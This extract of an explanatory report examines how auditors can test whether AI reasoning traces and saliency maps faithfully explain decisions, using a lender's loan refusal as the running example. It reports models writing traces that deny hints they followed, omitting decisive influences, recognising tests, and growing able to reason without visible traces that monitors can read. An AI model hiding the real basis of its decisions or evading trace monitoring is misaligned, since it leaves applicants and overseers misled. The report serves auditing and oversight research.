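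In a test, the method detected 34 of 40 biases that a model had been told to apply secretly. Its main weakness is that the two versions of an application may differ in more than the intended attribute. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes because of problems like this, but some flawed pairs probably remained. The method also can't detect a bias that hasn't been proposed.

They count a trace as acknowledging an attribute even if it mentions the attribute only to dismiss it. In loan decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast often dismissed demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a statement may be false. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question even though their answers had followed one. If the lender's trace had included a statement that the postcode was irrelevant, the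 officer would still have needed to test whether that was true.

Because exams differ from loan decisions, an auditor can't apply the 69.7% from Young's questions to a lender's postcodes. But the loan experiments show that traces omit influences on loan decisions too, so the officer still can't conclude that a factor had no influence just because the trace doesn't mention it.

### Disagreement between raters

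Someone has to decide whether each trace acknowledges the cue, and the decision can change the result considerably. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases:

| Method | What it looks for | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word search | Phrases that refer to the cue | 74.4% |
| Word search, then three language models | The same phrases; if there are none, the models vote on whether the trace relied on the cue | 82.6% |
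| Claude Sonnet 4 | Whether the trace treats the cue as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The highest and lowest rates are 12.9 percentage points apart. For the professor's opinion, the same two methods differ by 43.4 points. In 883 of those cases, the combined method counted an acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened twice. Many traces evidently mention the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason.

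Simple agreement between raters can hide this problem. The two methods gave the same verdict in 56.5% of the professor cases. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The combined method counted 97.3% of these traces as acknowledgements and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. Two raters labelling independently at those rates would agree about 53.7% of the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was only 0.06 for these traces, compared with 0.42 for the grader cue.

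The choice of method can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the combined method and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater. If a lender chose its model for its high acknowledgement rate, that rate may have been high because the rater was lenient.

This objection is serious for anyone who compares published rates or treats a single rate as a certificate. It is a much weaker defence of traces that omit an influence, because even under the most generous method, 17.4% of cases contained no acknowledgement. Some comparisons within a study also hold when the rater changes. When Gema and colleagues used a second judge, the rates were higher for every model, but their main findings held.

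Deciding what to measure resolves part of the disagreement. When a trace doesn't mention the postcode, the officer infers that it had no effect, so the officer needs to know how often traces mention a cue that changed the result. An employee who reads the trace to learn the reason for a refusal needs to know how often traces present such a cue as a reason. Suppose that in the lender's test another 18 traces repeat the employee's note without saying that it mattered. The rate is then 60% for mentions and 37.5% for acknowledged influence, and the auditor should report both.

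Human raters need a written rule too. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 traces. Their agreement was good (a kappa of 0.737), but they still disagreed on some traces. In the lender's test, two people should label the 80 traces without seeing each other's verdicts, and the auditor should report how often they disagreed. The Wilson interval doesn't include this uncertainty about the labels.

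### Incomplete traces

A trace can omit a cue and still be accurate about everything it mentions. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that cue tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since any readable explanation omits most of the model's computation.

Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and kept those in which the answer had changed to the one the cue suggested. They calculated the chance that at least one of several traces would acknowledge the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance rose to nearly 90% for 16 traces from gemma-3-4b, but stayed below 50% for two other small models. When the cue was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, adding traces hardly raised the chance. They conclude that the models could report the professor's influence but often left it out for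 brevity.

The figure of nearly 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If each trace had only a 13% chance of acknowledging the cue, independently of the others, 16 traces would include at least one acknowledgement 89% of the time. The lender's file contains only one trace, so the relevant figure is the chance for a single trace. The automated judge was also inaccurate. Measured against the researchers' own labels, only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

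Their distinction between unfaithful and merely incomplete traces is still useful for the claim that low income contributed to the refusal. A trace that omits the postcode may be right about income, and tests that edit the trace can help show whether its reasoning mattered. The distinction doesn't help with the claim that the postcode played no part, because either kind of trace could have left the postcode out.

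An auditor can still use this method to look for leads with little effort, by rerunning a refused application 16 times and reading all the traces. If one of them mentions the postcode, the auditor has something to investigate. If none does, the postcode could still have influenced the refusal, since sampling more traces hardly ever revealed the metadata cue either.

### Choosing cues for the lender's system

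Because the results depend so much on the model, the cue and the rater, the lender needs a test of its own system. The auditor should choose the cues, since a lender could pick one that its model nearly always acknowledges. At least one cue should be subtle, and it should reach the model the same way the postcode does, so if the form comes from a tool, the cue should be in the tool's output.

The cue also has to be strong enough to change a reasonable number of recommendations. If only five change and two of their traces acknowledge the cue, the acknowledgment rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 77%. When too few change, the auditor could use applications closer to the approval threshold, where a weak cue is more likely to change the result. The report should mention this choice, because traces may acknowledge the cue more or less often in borderline cases.

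Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and the auditor should check the traces for signs of this. Gema and colleagues found such signs in 14.1% of Kimi K2.6's responses when the user's message summarised the user's views, though the rate was below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models. Removing those responses barely changed their results. A note that looks like part of normal business is less likely than a professor's opinion to make a model recognise the test.

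An auditor can use the postcode as the cue by swapping it and counting how many traces cite it when the recommendation changes. But the swaps alone show whether the postcode affects the recommendation, so the traces add little. The acknowledgement rate is more useful for factors nobody has thought to swap, such as the applicant's first name or the tone of a cover letter, because the reviewer then has only the trace as evidence.

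## Testing whether the reasoning trace produced the answer

Cue tests can show that a trace leaves something out, but not whether the reasoning in the trace affected the answer. The lender's model might have recommended refusal whatever it wrote about income. An auditor can test this by changing the trace and checking whether the recommendation changes.

### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and removing a trace

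In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced four tests of whether a reasoning trace produced the answer. They gave a 175-billion-parameter language model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged about four sentences.

In one test, researchers cut each trace off after every sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence of a four-sentence trace as after the whole trace, it probably didn't need the other three sentences.

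In another, they inserted an error and let the model continue writing from there. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. In the original trace, the model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it had evidently used the altered sentence.

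They also had a language model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, in case the original wording carried information that a human reader would miss. They didn't reword whole traces because the last sentence usually states the answer. They also replaced the trace with rows of dots to test whether the model benefits from the extra processing that a longer text allows, whatever the text says.

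Lanham and colleagues summarised the first two tests by plotting how often the answer matched the original against how much of the trace came before the cut or error. Their score is the area between this curve and 100%, so it is zero if the cut or error never changes the answer.

Suppose an auditor does this with 100 of the lender's four-sentence traces. With no trace at all, 10 recommendations differ from the original ones. With one, two and three sentences, 8, 5 and 2 differ, and with all four none do. If straight lines join the points, the area is:

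¼ × [(0.10 + 0.08)/2 + (0.08 + 0.05)/2 + (0.05 + 0.02)/2 + (0.02 + 0)/2] = 0.05

Lanham and colleagues found scores from 0.02 to 0.44 when they cut traces short:

| Questions | Score, trace cut short | Score, error inserted | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic, from a Chinese civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
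| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a text | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| School science, harder set | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| School science, easier set | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Having the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time in algebra and less than 10% in the three science sets. The same model's answers can therefore depend heavily on the trace for one task and very little for another. Rewording the traces made little difference to accuracy and the dots didn't improve it, so the benefit seemed to come from the traces' content.

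The model relied on its trace least where it already did well without one. But on the logic questions, the trace changed many answers even though it improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, presumably because it made answers worse about as often as it made them better. A lender therefore can't conclude that traces have no effect on its system's answers just because the system is equally accurate without them.

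Larger models relied less on their reasoning traces. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, models also relied less on the trace when they were larger and when the sums were easier.

### Interpreting an unchanged answer

If editing the trace changes the answer, something about the trace mattered, but an unchanged answer can have several causes. Suppose an auditor edits the lender's trace so that the applicant has €900 a month left over instead of €300, and the system still recommends refusal. The system may not have used the trace, or it may have used it and detected that €900 doesn't match the form.

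The auditor should therefore let the model continue writing after the edit, as Lanham and colleagues did, and read the continuation. An explicit correction is reassuring, but models sometimes correct errors without writing the correction down. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the right value, 13, without comment, so someone who followed the written steps would not reach the model's answer.

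Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers, so they couldn't verify their tests' results. They present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and a trace can pass all four tests and still omit a decisive factor.

### Newer versions of the tests

The lender's file contains one trace, whereas Lanham and colleagues scored whole sets of questions. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts their tests to score a single trace. For a trace with eight sentences, the tester makes eight versions, each of which keeps the text up to a different sentence and deletes the rest or replaces it with "(...)". If the answer stops changing after the second sentence, the remaining six count as unfaithful under the paper's method.

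That verdict is too harsh for a compliance file, because the six sentences might accurately describe further grounds for refusal that weren't needed once the model had the first one. "No measurable effect on this recommendation" would be a fairer label. The auditor should also run each version several times.

Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole trace with a single "..." because they found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. They call the trace faithful if the answer changes. They apply this test to traces that failed a cue test, and an incomplete trace can still count as faithful.

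Filler text has become harder to interpret. Lanham and colleagues found that it did not improve accuracy, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a blog post from September 2026, reports that it did for a current model. When Astra was not allowed to write out its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT), adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its accuracy on competition maths by about 12 percentage points. Accuracy also rose slightly on some other tasks and fell on one.

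The numbers contain no information about the maths problem, so the model must have used the extra processing for something it didn't write down. If an auditor removes a trace from a model like this and the answer changes, the cause may be the loss of processing time rather than of the reasons in the trace. To tell which, the auditor should compare the model's answers with the original trace, with no trace, and with filler of about the same length.

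### The dispute over what traces are worth

Barez and colleagues argue that traces are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability. They say a faithful explanation should use sound reasoning, have a causal effect on the answer and disclose all the relevant causes. By their causal test, a statement is irrelevant and doesn't belong in the explanation if replacing it with its opposite gives the same answer.

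Barez and colleagues cite a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with invented arithmetic that ended in 4. When the researchers traced the influences inside the model, they found that the hint had produced the answer and the written steps had little effect on it. Barez and colleagues prefer methods that don't require trusting the trace, such as changing the inputs or the model's internal activity and observing what happens.

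Three publications from 2025 are more optimistic: *Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, and *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They argue that because a model has a fixed number of layers, it can carry out only so many steps in a row before it has to produce a token. If a task needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The trace then contains information that the answer depends on, so a reader can learn from it even if it is incomplete.

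According to Li and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues distinguish between a trace that rationalises an answer and one that is part of the computation. The second kind is the useful one for monitoring a system while it runs. In support of this use, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

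The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both the Barez and the Korbak papers. Both sides accept that traces are often incomplete. Barez and colleagues don't require a trace to match the computation step by step, and accept that an incomplete trace can give enough insight for a particular task. They also want people to keep using traces for communication.

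Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the two sides want to use traces for different purposes. A company that scans a million traces for signs of fraud benefits from each case it catches, even if it misses others. Barez and colleagues are thinking of a doctor or judge who relies on a single explanation of a decision. The optimists' argument doesn't support the compliance officer's claim about the postcode. An intermediate result has to appear in the trace only if the model couldn't reach its answer without writing it down, and a model doesn't need to write down a postcode that is already on the form.

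For the claim about low income, the argument could help, provided that assessing a loan is hard enough.

### Evidence from inside the model

A reader may not be able to use a trace even when it is connected to the model's computation. Li and colleagues ran two experiments on this, which led them to propose the licensing statement described earlier.

In the first, the model DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers looked for a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a pattern that varies with whether the trace identifies a flaw. Simple classifiers scored between 0.84 and 0.98 at detecting this and two other reasoning steps from the activity, where 0.5 is guessing. This is weaker evidence than the scores suggest, because the model had just reread its own trace and classifiers given only the text did about as well.

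So they *ablated* that direction, holding the model's activity along it at an average value while the model read the code and wrote its analysis. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Ablating each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. The direction also seemed to affect the trace, since 13 of the 27 traces that had identified a flaw no longer did so after the ablation.

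The result for the verdicts is borderline (p = 0.051), and random directions also changed quite a few of them. It is still some evidence that an internal signal connected with the stated reasoning influences the answer. It doesn't establish that the influence passed through the written words, because the researchers changed the model's activity from the start, not only the trace.

They then asked a panel of three OpenAI models to judge the analyses. Each panel member saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, far more than most auditors get. The panel sorted 42% of the DeepSeek-14B analyses correctly into three categories, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Across the three models whose work it judged, the panel recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Under stricter instructions, it rejected almost every analysis.

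In one case the model generated an argument that a null character, which marks the end of a piece of text in the C language, could make a program reserve too little memory. The argument sounds technical and coherent, but it is wrong because the functions involved all stop at the same character. The panel accepted it, but two human reviewers rejected it.

The second experiment had the opposite result. Li and colleagues added a false claim that an expert supported a particular wrong answer, and in 48 cases the model switched from a correct answer to that one. A monitor given the question, the correct answer, the trace and the model's answer correctly classified all 22 selected cases as changed or unchanged. But the final answer was wrong in every changed case and right in every unchanged one, so comparing the model's answer with the correct one, without reading the trace, would also have classified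 all 22 correctly.

To find out where in the model the expert's influence arose, the researchers copied internal activity from a run without the claim into a run with it. They measured how far this restored the original preference:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the model's preference for the correct option over the suggested one. If m is 2 without the expert, −2 with the expert and 1 after the copying, R is 3/4, so the copying restored three quarters of the lost preference. Copying at a useful location would restore more in the changed cases than in similar unchanged ones. None of the seven analyses found a small part of the model where this reliably happened. An initial scan looked promising, but the effect disappeared in stricter tests.

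The influence may be spread across the model, or the methods may have been too weak to find it. Li and colleagues don't conclude that the traces were unfaithful, and about 73% of those they examined mention the expert. But a supervisor told that a monitor was right every time should ask what it could have got right without the trace, and shouldn't assume that anyone understands how the model reached its answers.

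### What models can now do without writing

The argument for trusting traces on hard tasks depends on how difficult a task must be to count as hard, and that threshold has risen quickly. Researchers measure it with a *time horizon*, the estimated time a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time, in this case without written reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

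GPT-6 Astra broke with that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The researchers had previously expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028. Their new estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks in ten of the benchmarks. To get a sensible figure, they added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. Without that assumption, the estimate is 2.5 hours, which is almost meaningless.

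The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found a similar jump. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

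Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without a trace. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that they do so when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Developers already want better prediction, so they can produce this ability without aiming for it. OpenAI treats this ability as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through traces to become harder as models become more intelligent.

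A time horizon for maths doesn't apply to every task. Without writing, Astra solved only 31% of the sudokus in the September tests and 15% of a similar number puzzle, but it answered every question that required a chain of up to ten lookups. Even if a model can do a task without writing, it may still write down its working and use it, as people do with sums they could have done in their heads. For many tasks, the hard-task argument therefore no longer guarantees that the model used its written reasoning, and only tests on the particular system can show whether it did. The argument still has some force for work that would take a person many hours, such as reconstructing a company's accounts.

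Developers may also be able to train models to put more of their reasoning into the trace. Li and colleagues cite Jia and colleagues (2026), who treat a stronger flow of information through the trace as a way to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. If a supplier advertises such training, an auditor can use the tests above to check whether the lender's traces influence its recommendations more than before.

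### Why the loan refusal is an easy case

The reasoning in the lender's trace consists of three subtractions:

€1,900 − €850 − €340 − €410 = €300

The model then has to compare €300 with the lender's policy. Astra and GPT-5.5 both answered every question in a set of 500 arithmetic problems without writing anything, and Astra solved 97% of a set of school maths word problems. A current model doesn't need a trace to refuse this loan, so the hard-task argument gives little reason to think the trace produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues' results also suggest that models are most likely to ignore what they write when the task is easy. The hard-task argument would apply better to an application from a business with several subsidiaries and years of accounts.

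The auditor can start by removing the trace, which is possible even with some rented models. Researchers testing Astra set its reasoning effort to low, instructed it to answer immediately, and confirmed from the token counts that it had done no hidden reasoning. Suppose the auditor reruns 300 refused applications normally, and the system again recommends refusal in 288. Without reasoning, it recommends refusal in 276. Removing the trace reduces refusals by only 12, or 4% of the sample, so most refusals don't seem to depend on it. The auditor should also count how many individual recommendations changed in either direction, because opposite changes cancel out in the totals.

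Editing a trace requires more access because the auditor has to put the altered text where the model's own reasoning would be. This takes an open-weight model or the supplier's help. Pasting an edited summary into the prompt is a poor substitute, since the model may treat it as information from a user.

With that access, the auditor can run the tests on the lender's own wording:

| Change to the trace | If the recommendation changes | If it doesn't |
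|---|---|---|
| Stop before the sentence that gives €300 | The rest of the trace mattered | The model had already settled on refusal, or did the sum silently |
| Replace €300 with €900 | The model used the figure | It ignored the figure, corrected it or had another ground for refusal |
| Reword the trace but keep the figures | Something in the wording mattered, or the new version lost information | The exact wording probably didn't matter |
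| Replace the trace with filler of the same length | The content mattered | The content wasn't needed |

In each case the auditor needs to know how often the recommendation changes when the model continues from an unaltered trace. If it changes from refusal to approval in 5 of 300 runs with the unaltered trace, and in 240 of 300 after the auditor changes the figure to €900, the lender has good evidence that its system uses the figure in the trace. The lender could then write that the stated monthly surplus affected most of the refusals in the sample, which is a far better basis for a refusal letter than an untested trace.

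Passing these tests would still not rule out the postcode's influence on the decision, because the postcode may have affected what the model wrote in the trace. The model might call an income "too low" when the form has one postcode, but call the same income "modest but stable" and recommend approval when it has another. Both traces would pass the tests above, and neither would mention a postcode.

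An auditor can look for this by swapping traces between two versions of an application that differ only in the postcode. These invented figures show how often the system recommends refusal.

| | Trace written for postcode A | Trace written for postcode B |
|---|---|---|
| Form with postcode A | 70% | 44% |
| Form with postcode B | 66% | 40% |

Changing both the form and the trace from A to B reduces refusals by 30 percentage points, from 70% to 40%. Changing only the form reduces them by 4 points, and changing only the trace by 26. Most of the postcode's effect therefore passes through the trace. In this example, the trace helped produce the refusal, and the officer's claim that the postcode played no part is false.

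## Checking what was selected for submission and how reviewers read it

An auditor can test whether a trace or map is faithful and still not know why the lender chose to file it. The lender may have made several saliency maps and filed only the most presentable. The evidence can also fail if the reviewer accepts whatever is in the file.

### Why it matters who picks the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations produced after a decision can't serve their legal purpose when the parties' interests are opposed. In a cooperative setting, such as a company building a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it, everyone benefits from the most informative explanation. But when a bank refuses a loan and the applicant suspects discrimination, the bank benefits from an explanation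 that the applicant can't contest.

The legal purpose of an explanation is to help people trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and a false explanation does not help with any of these. But Bordt and colleagues argue that for a complicated model, there is no single true account of how much each input contributed. Methods such as SHAP and LIME make different assumptions and can give different results, each of them defensible. A bank can therefore choose the result that suits it without falsifying anything, and an examiner has no correct explanation to compare it with.

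Their experiments show how much choice there can be among explanations. They used four methods to explain one person's result from a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. SHAP gave a lot of weight to age, while another method put capital gains first. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 *counterfactual explanations* for each applicant, which are statements such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher". A lender could easily choose one that doesn't involve the postcode.

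The choice of model gives the company still more freedom. Two models of diabetes progression agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. In a constructed example, changing the reference data that SHAP uses for comparison moved almost all the importance from one feature to another.

### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements between explanations. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

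Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. They measured *rank agreement*, the share of the top features that two methods put in the same position. For a model that sorts news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so two methods typically agreed on the position of about one of the top 11 words. The methods disagreed more on German credit applications, which have 20 features, than on criminal records, which have seven. However, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank agreement of 0.85 on photographs divided into large patches.

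In a separate study, they showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns against reading too much into such comparisons. A plain gradient and SHAP compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. Disagreement is informative only when the methods explain the same output and share settings such as the baseline. This is a fair correction when judging which method is more reliable, but it does little to weaken the argument about selection. Bordt and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that these differences are the point they are making.

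Even a single method can give the lender a choice of explanations. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same model and the same credit applicant, whom the model confidently rated a bad risk. In one run, the top three factors were the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the current account and credit history. The runs differed only in SHAP's random sampling. Hwang and colleagues advise treating one run as a draw from a distribution.

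An honest analyst who runs SHAP once therefore files one of several possible maps, while a less honest one can rerun it until it produces a map they prefer. If the postcode appeared in the top three features in 60% of runs, three runs would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of producing at least one map with the postcode outside the top three.

The agreement between the lender's attention map and its saliency map is also less reassuring than it looks. In a preliminary look at a few sentences, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found only weak and inconsistent correlations between attention weights and a measure related to SHAP. The lender's maps may agree because income dominates this application, but the lender may also have made a dozen maps and filed two that matched, so the auditor should ask how many it made.

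Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that companies can also deliberately shape explanations to make harmful decisions look harmless.

### Taking the choice away from the lender

A lender can be selective about which explanations it submits without trying to hide discrimination, and most lenders probably aren't trying to. The compliance officer would presumably rather learn about a postcode problem before the supervisor does, and Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations are useful when everyone wants to find the problem. Even then, an analyst who gets one map that is dark over income and another that is dark over the postcode may well assume the second is a glitch.

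The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the lender is honest, because the remedy is the same either way. Before seeing any maps, the auditor writes down the model version, the method and its settings, the number of runs and the result that would count against the lender. The auditor then draws applications at random from the event log and runs the tool on them, or watches the lender do so, since auditing standards give more weight to evidence that auditors obtain directly.

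Suppose the postcode is among the top three fields on the maps for 10% of refusals. A lender that picks one refusal for its file can easily avoid those, but a random sample of 30 refusals from the log would miss all of them only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The log must be complete, so the auditor should compare the number of refusals in it with another count, such as the number of refusal letters sent.

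This procedure still leaves the lender some freedom. The lender may have tried several models and launched the one with the most presentable maps. The auditor's preferred method also isn't necessarily the correct one.

Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the explanations and test its decisions. This is good advice for checking the officer's claim about the postcode. But they go too far in calling explanations "useless" in such cases, because the examiner can still use a map to decide what to test first, and a refused applicant still needs an account of their own case.

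### What access the auditor needs

Casper and colleagues distinguish between several kinds of access. The last column of the table applies them to the lender.

| Access | What the auditor can see or do | What this allows at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and see outputs | Swap postcodes, delete fields, compute SHAP scores from reruns |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as output probabilities | Detect changes too small to alter the recommendation |
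| White-box | Use the model's weights, internal activity and gradients, and train it further | Recompute the attention map, scramble the weights, plant an influence through training |
| Outside-the-box | Read documentation, code, data and internal test results | Draw a sample from the log, find out which maps the lender made and did not file |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. Developers who know the tests in advance can adjust the system's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Auditors also can't examine components separately. If swapping postcodes in loan applications changes nothing, the model may ignore the postcode, or other software may remove it before it reaches the model. The lender could later change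 that software and expose a bias the audit had missed.

Cen and Alur take a more favourable view of queries in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because its results show how the system would behave in practice. The results show this only if the auditor is querying the system that handles real applications. The auditor can check this by rerunning some logged cases and comparing the new recommendations with the logged ones.

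The two papers are compatible, despite the title of the first. Queries can refute the officer's claim about the postcode, but they don't help check how the lender drew its attention map.

Suppliers may refuse deeper access for fear of leaks. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce that risk. The supplier can run the auditor's analyses on its own servers without releasing the weights, or let auditors work on its premises under confidentiality agreements, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. They also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had. If the lender's supplier refuses both arrangements, the report should state that nobody outside the company has checked the attention map.

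### Evidence from the wrong case

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested whether a language model acting as an auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, would detect that its evidence belonged to a different case. The model wrote reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, including an AI Act provision on exceptions to high-risk status. In each report, it had to identify the issues, such as who has which duty, and cite evidence for its findings.

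Yoo kept the passages, instructions and auditor the same and varied only the evidence, in ten versions, which gave 600 reports. One version had no evidence beyond the passage. Another added key sentences from the passage with notes (*surface evidence*). Several contained *internal evidence*, taken from tools that examine the activity of a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processes the passage. This evidence included readable labels for patterns in the activity, such as "transparency", and words suggested by the activity partway through the model's computation. In one version, Yoo supplied internal evidence from a different passage, in the same format, without telling the auditor.

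The auditor was told to cite evidence only if it directly supported a finding, but it cited 10.13 items per report when the internal evidence came from the right case and 9.65 when it came from the wrong one. It seems to have favored readable labels, citing 93% of those from the right case and 96% of those from the wrong one.

Human reviewers then scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5, using reference answers they had prepared from the passages alone. Higher scores are better, except on misuse of evidence, where lower scores are better.

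| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface evidence | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

All 60 reports written with evidence from the wrong case relied on that irrelevant evidence and got the worst possible misuse score. Even so, 39 of them scored at least 4 for correctness, because the auditor also had the passage and could interpret it well. Only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

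A human auditor of the lender's file would be in a similar position. The application form alone makes a refusal for low income look sensible, so the auditor could reach a reasonable conclusion while citing another applicant's map. A supervisor who checked only the conclusion would miss the mistake.

Internal evidence from the right case didn't help much either, and it made reports less useful and less well grounded in the passage than surface evidence did. Supplying both kinds gave the most useful reports, but those packages contained about 23 items on average, compared with about 3 for surface evidence alone, so Yoo can't tell whether the mix or the quantity helped. In a separate test on short questions, Yoo looked for places inside Gemma that controlled its answers. Yoo found a narrow effect for questions about legal duties, which disappeared when the prompt was reworded, although the readable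 labels suggested a much broader understanding.

Both models are small by 2026 standards, and Yoo tested only one auditor, so a stronger model might have detected the mismatch. But size may not fully explain the failure, since the panel of OpenAI models described earlier also accepted most of the incorrect analyses it judged. The reviewers' scores are also uncertain, because on a subset of 20 cases, two reviewers gave the same correctness score only 48% of the time, although they were usually within a point of each other. Yoo did not test human auditors.

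### What human readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 online workers one case each. Every case had a picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's moral verdict and the reasoning behind it. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted an error in the rest.

| Reasoning shown | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
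| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers were least likely to notice omissions, the errors that matter most for the postcode. Even the 39.4% overstates how well readers detected errors, because 15.5% of readers reported an error when there was none. Confident wording made readers less likely to report errors. They did so in 50.4% of cases with cautious wording but only 40.5% with words such as "definitely". Readers who missed an error trusted the model about as much as readers who saw reasoning with no planted error.

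These were moral judgements by people untrained in auditing, and some readers may have thought the missing steps too obvious to state. But the lender's reader probably has a harder task, because Park and colleagues removed steps that the argument needed, whereas a trace that never mentions the postcode can be a complete argument about income.

Specific questions can help, but they can also lead to false alarms. When Park and colleagues asked models a general question about errors in the same kind of reasoning, the models detected 31% of omissions. When asked about omissions, they detected 90% but also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

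In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They showed high school graduates difficult science and maths problems with a model's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants earned more if they judged the answers correctly.

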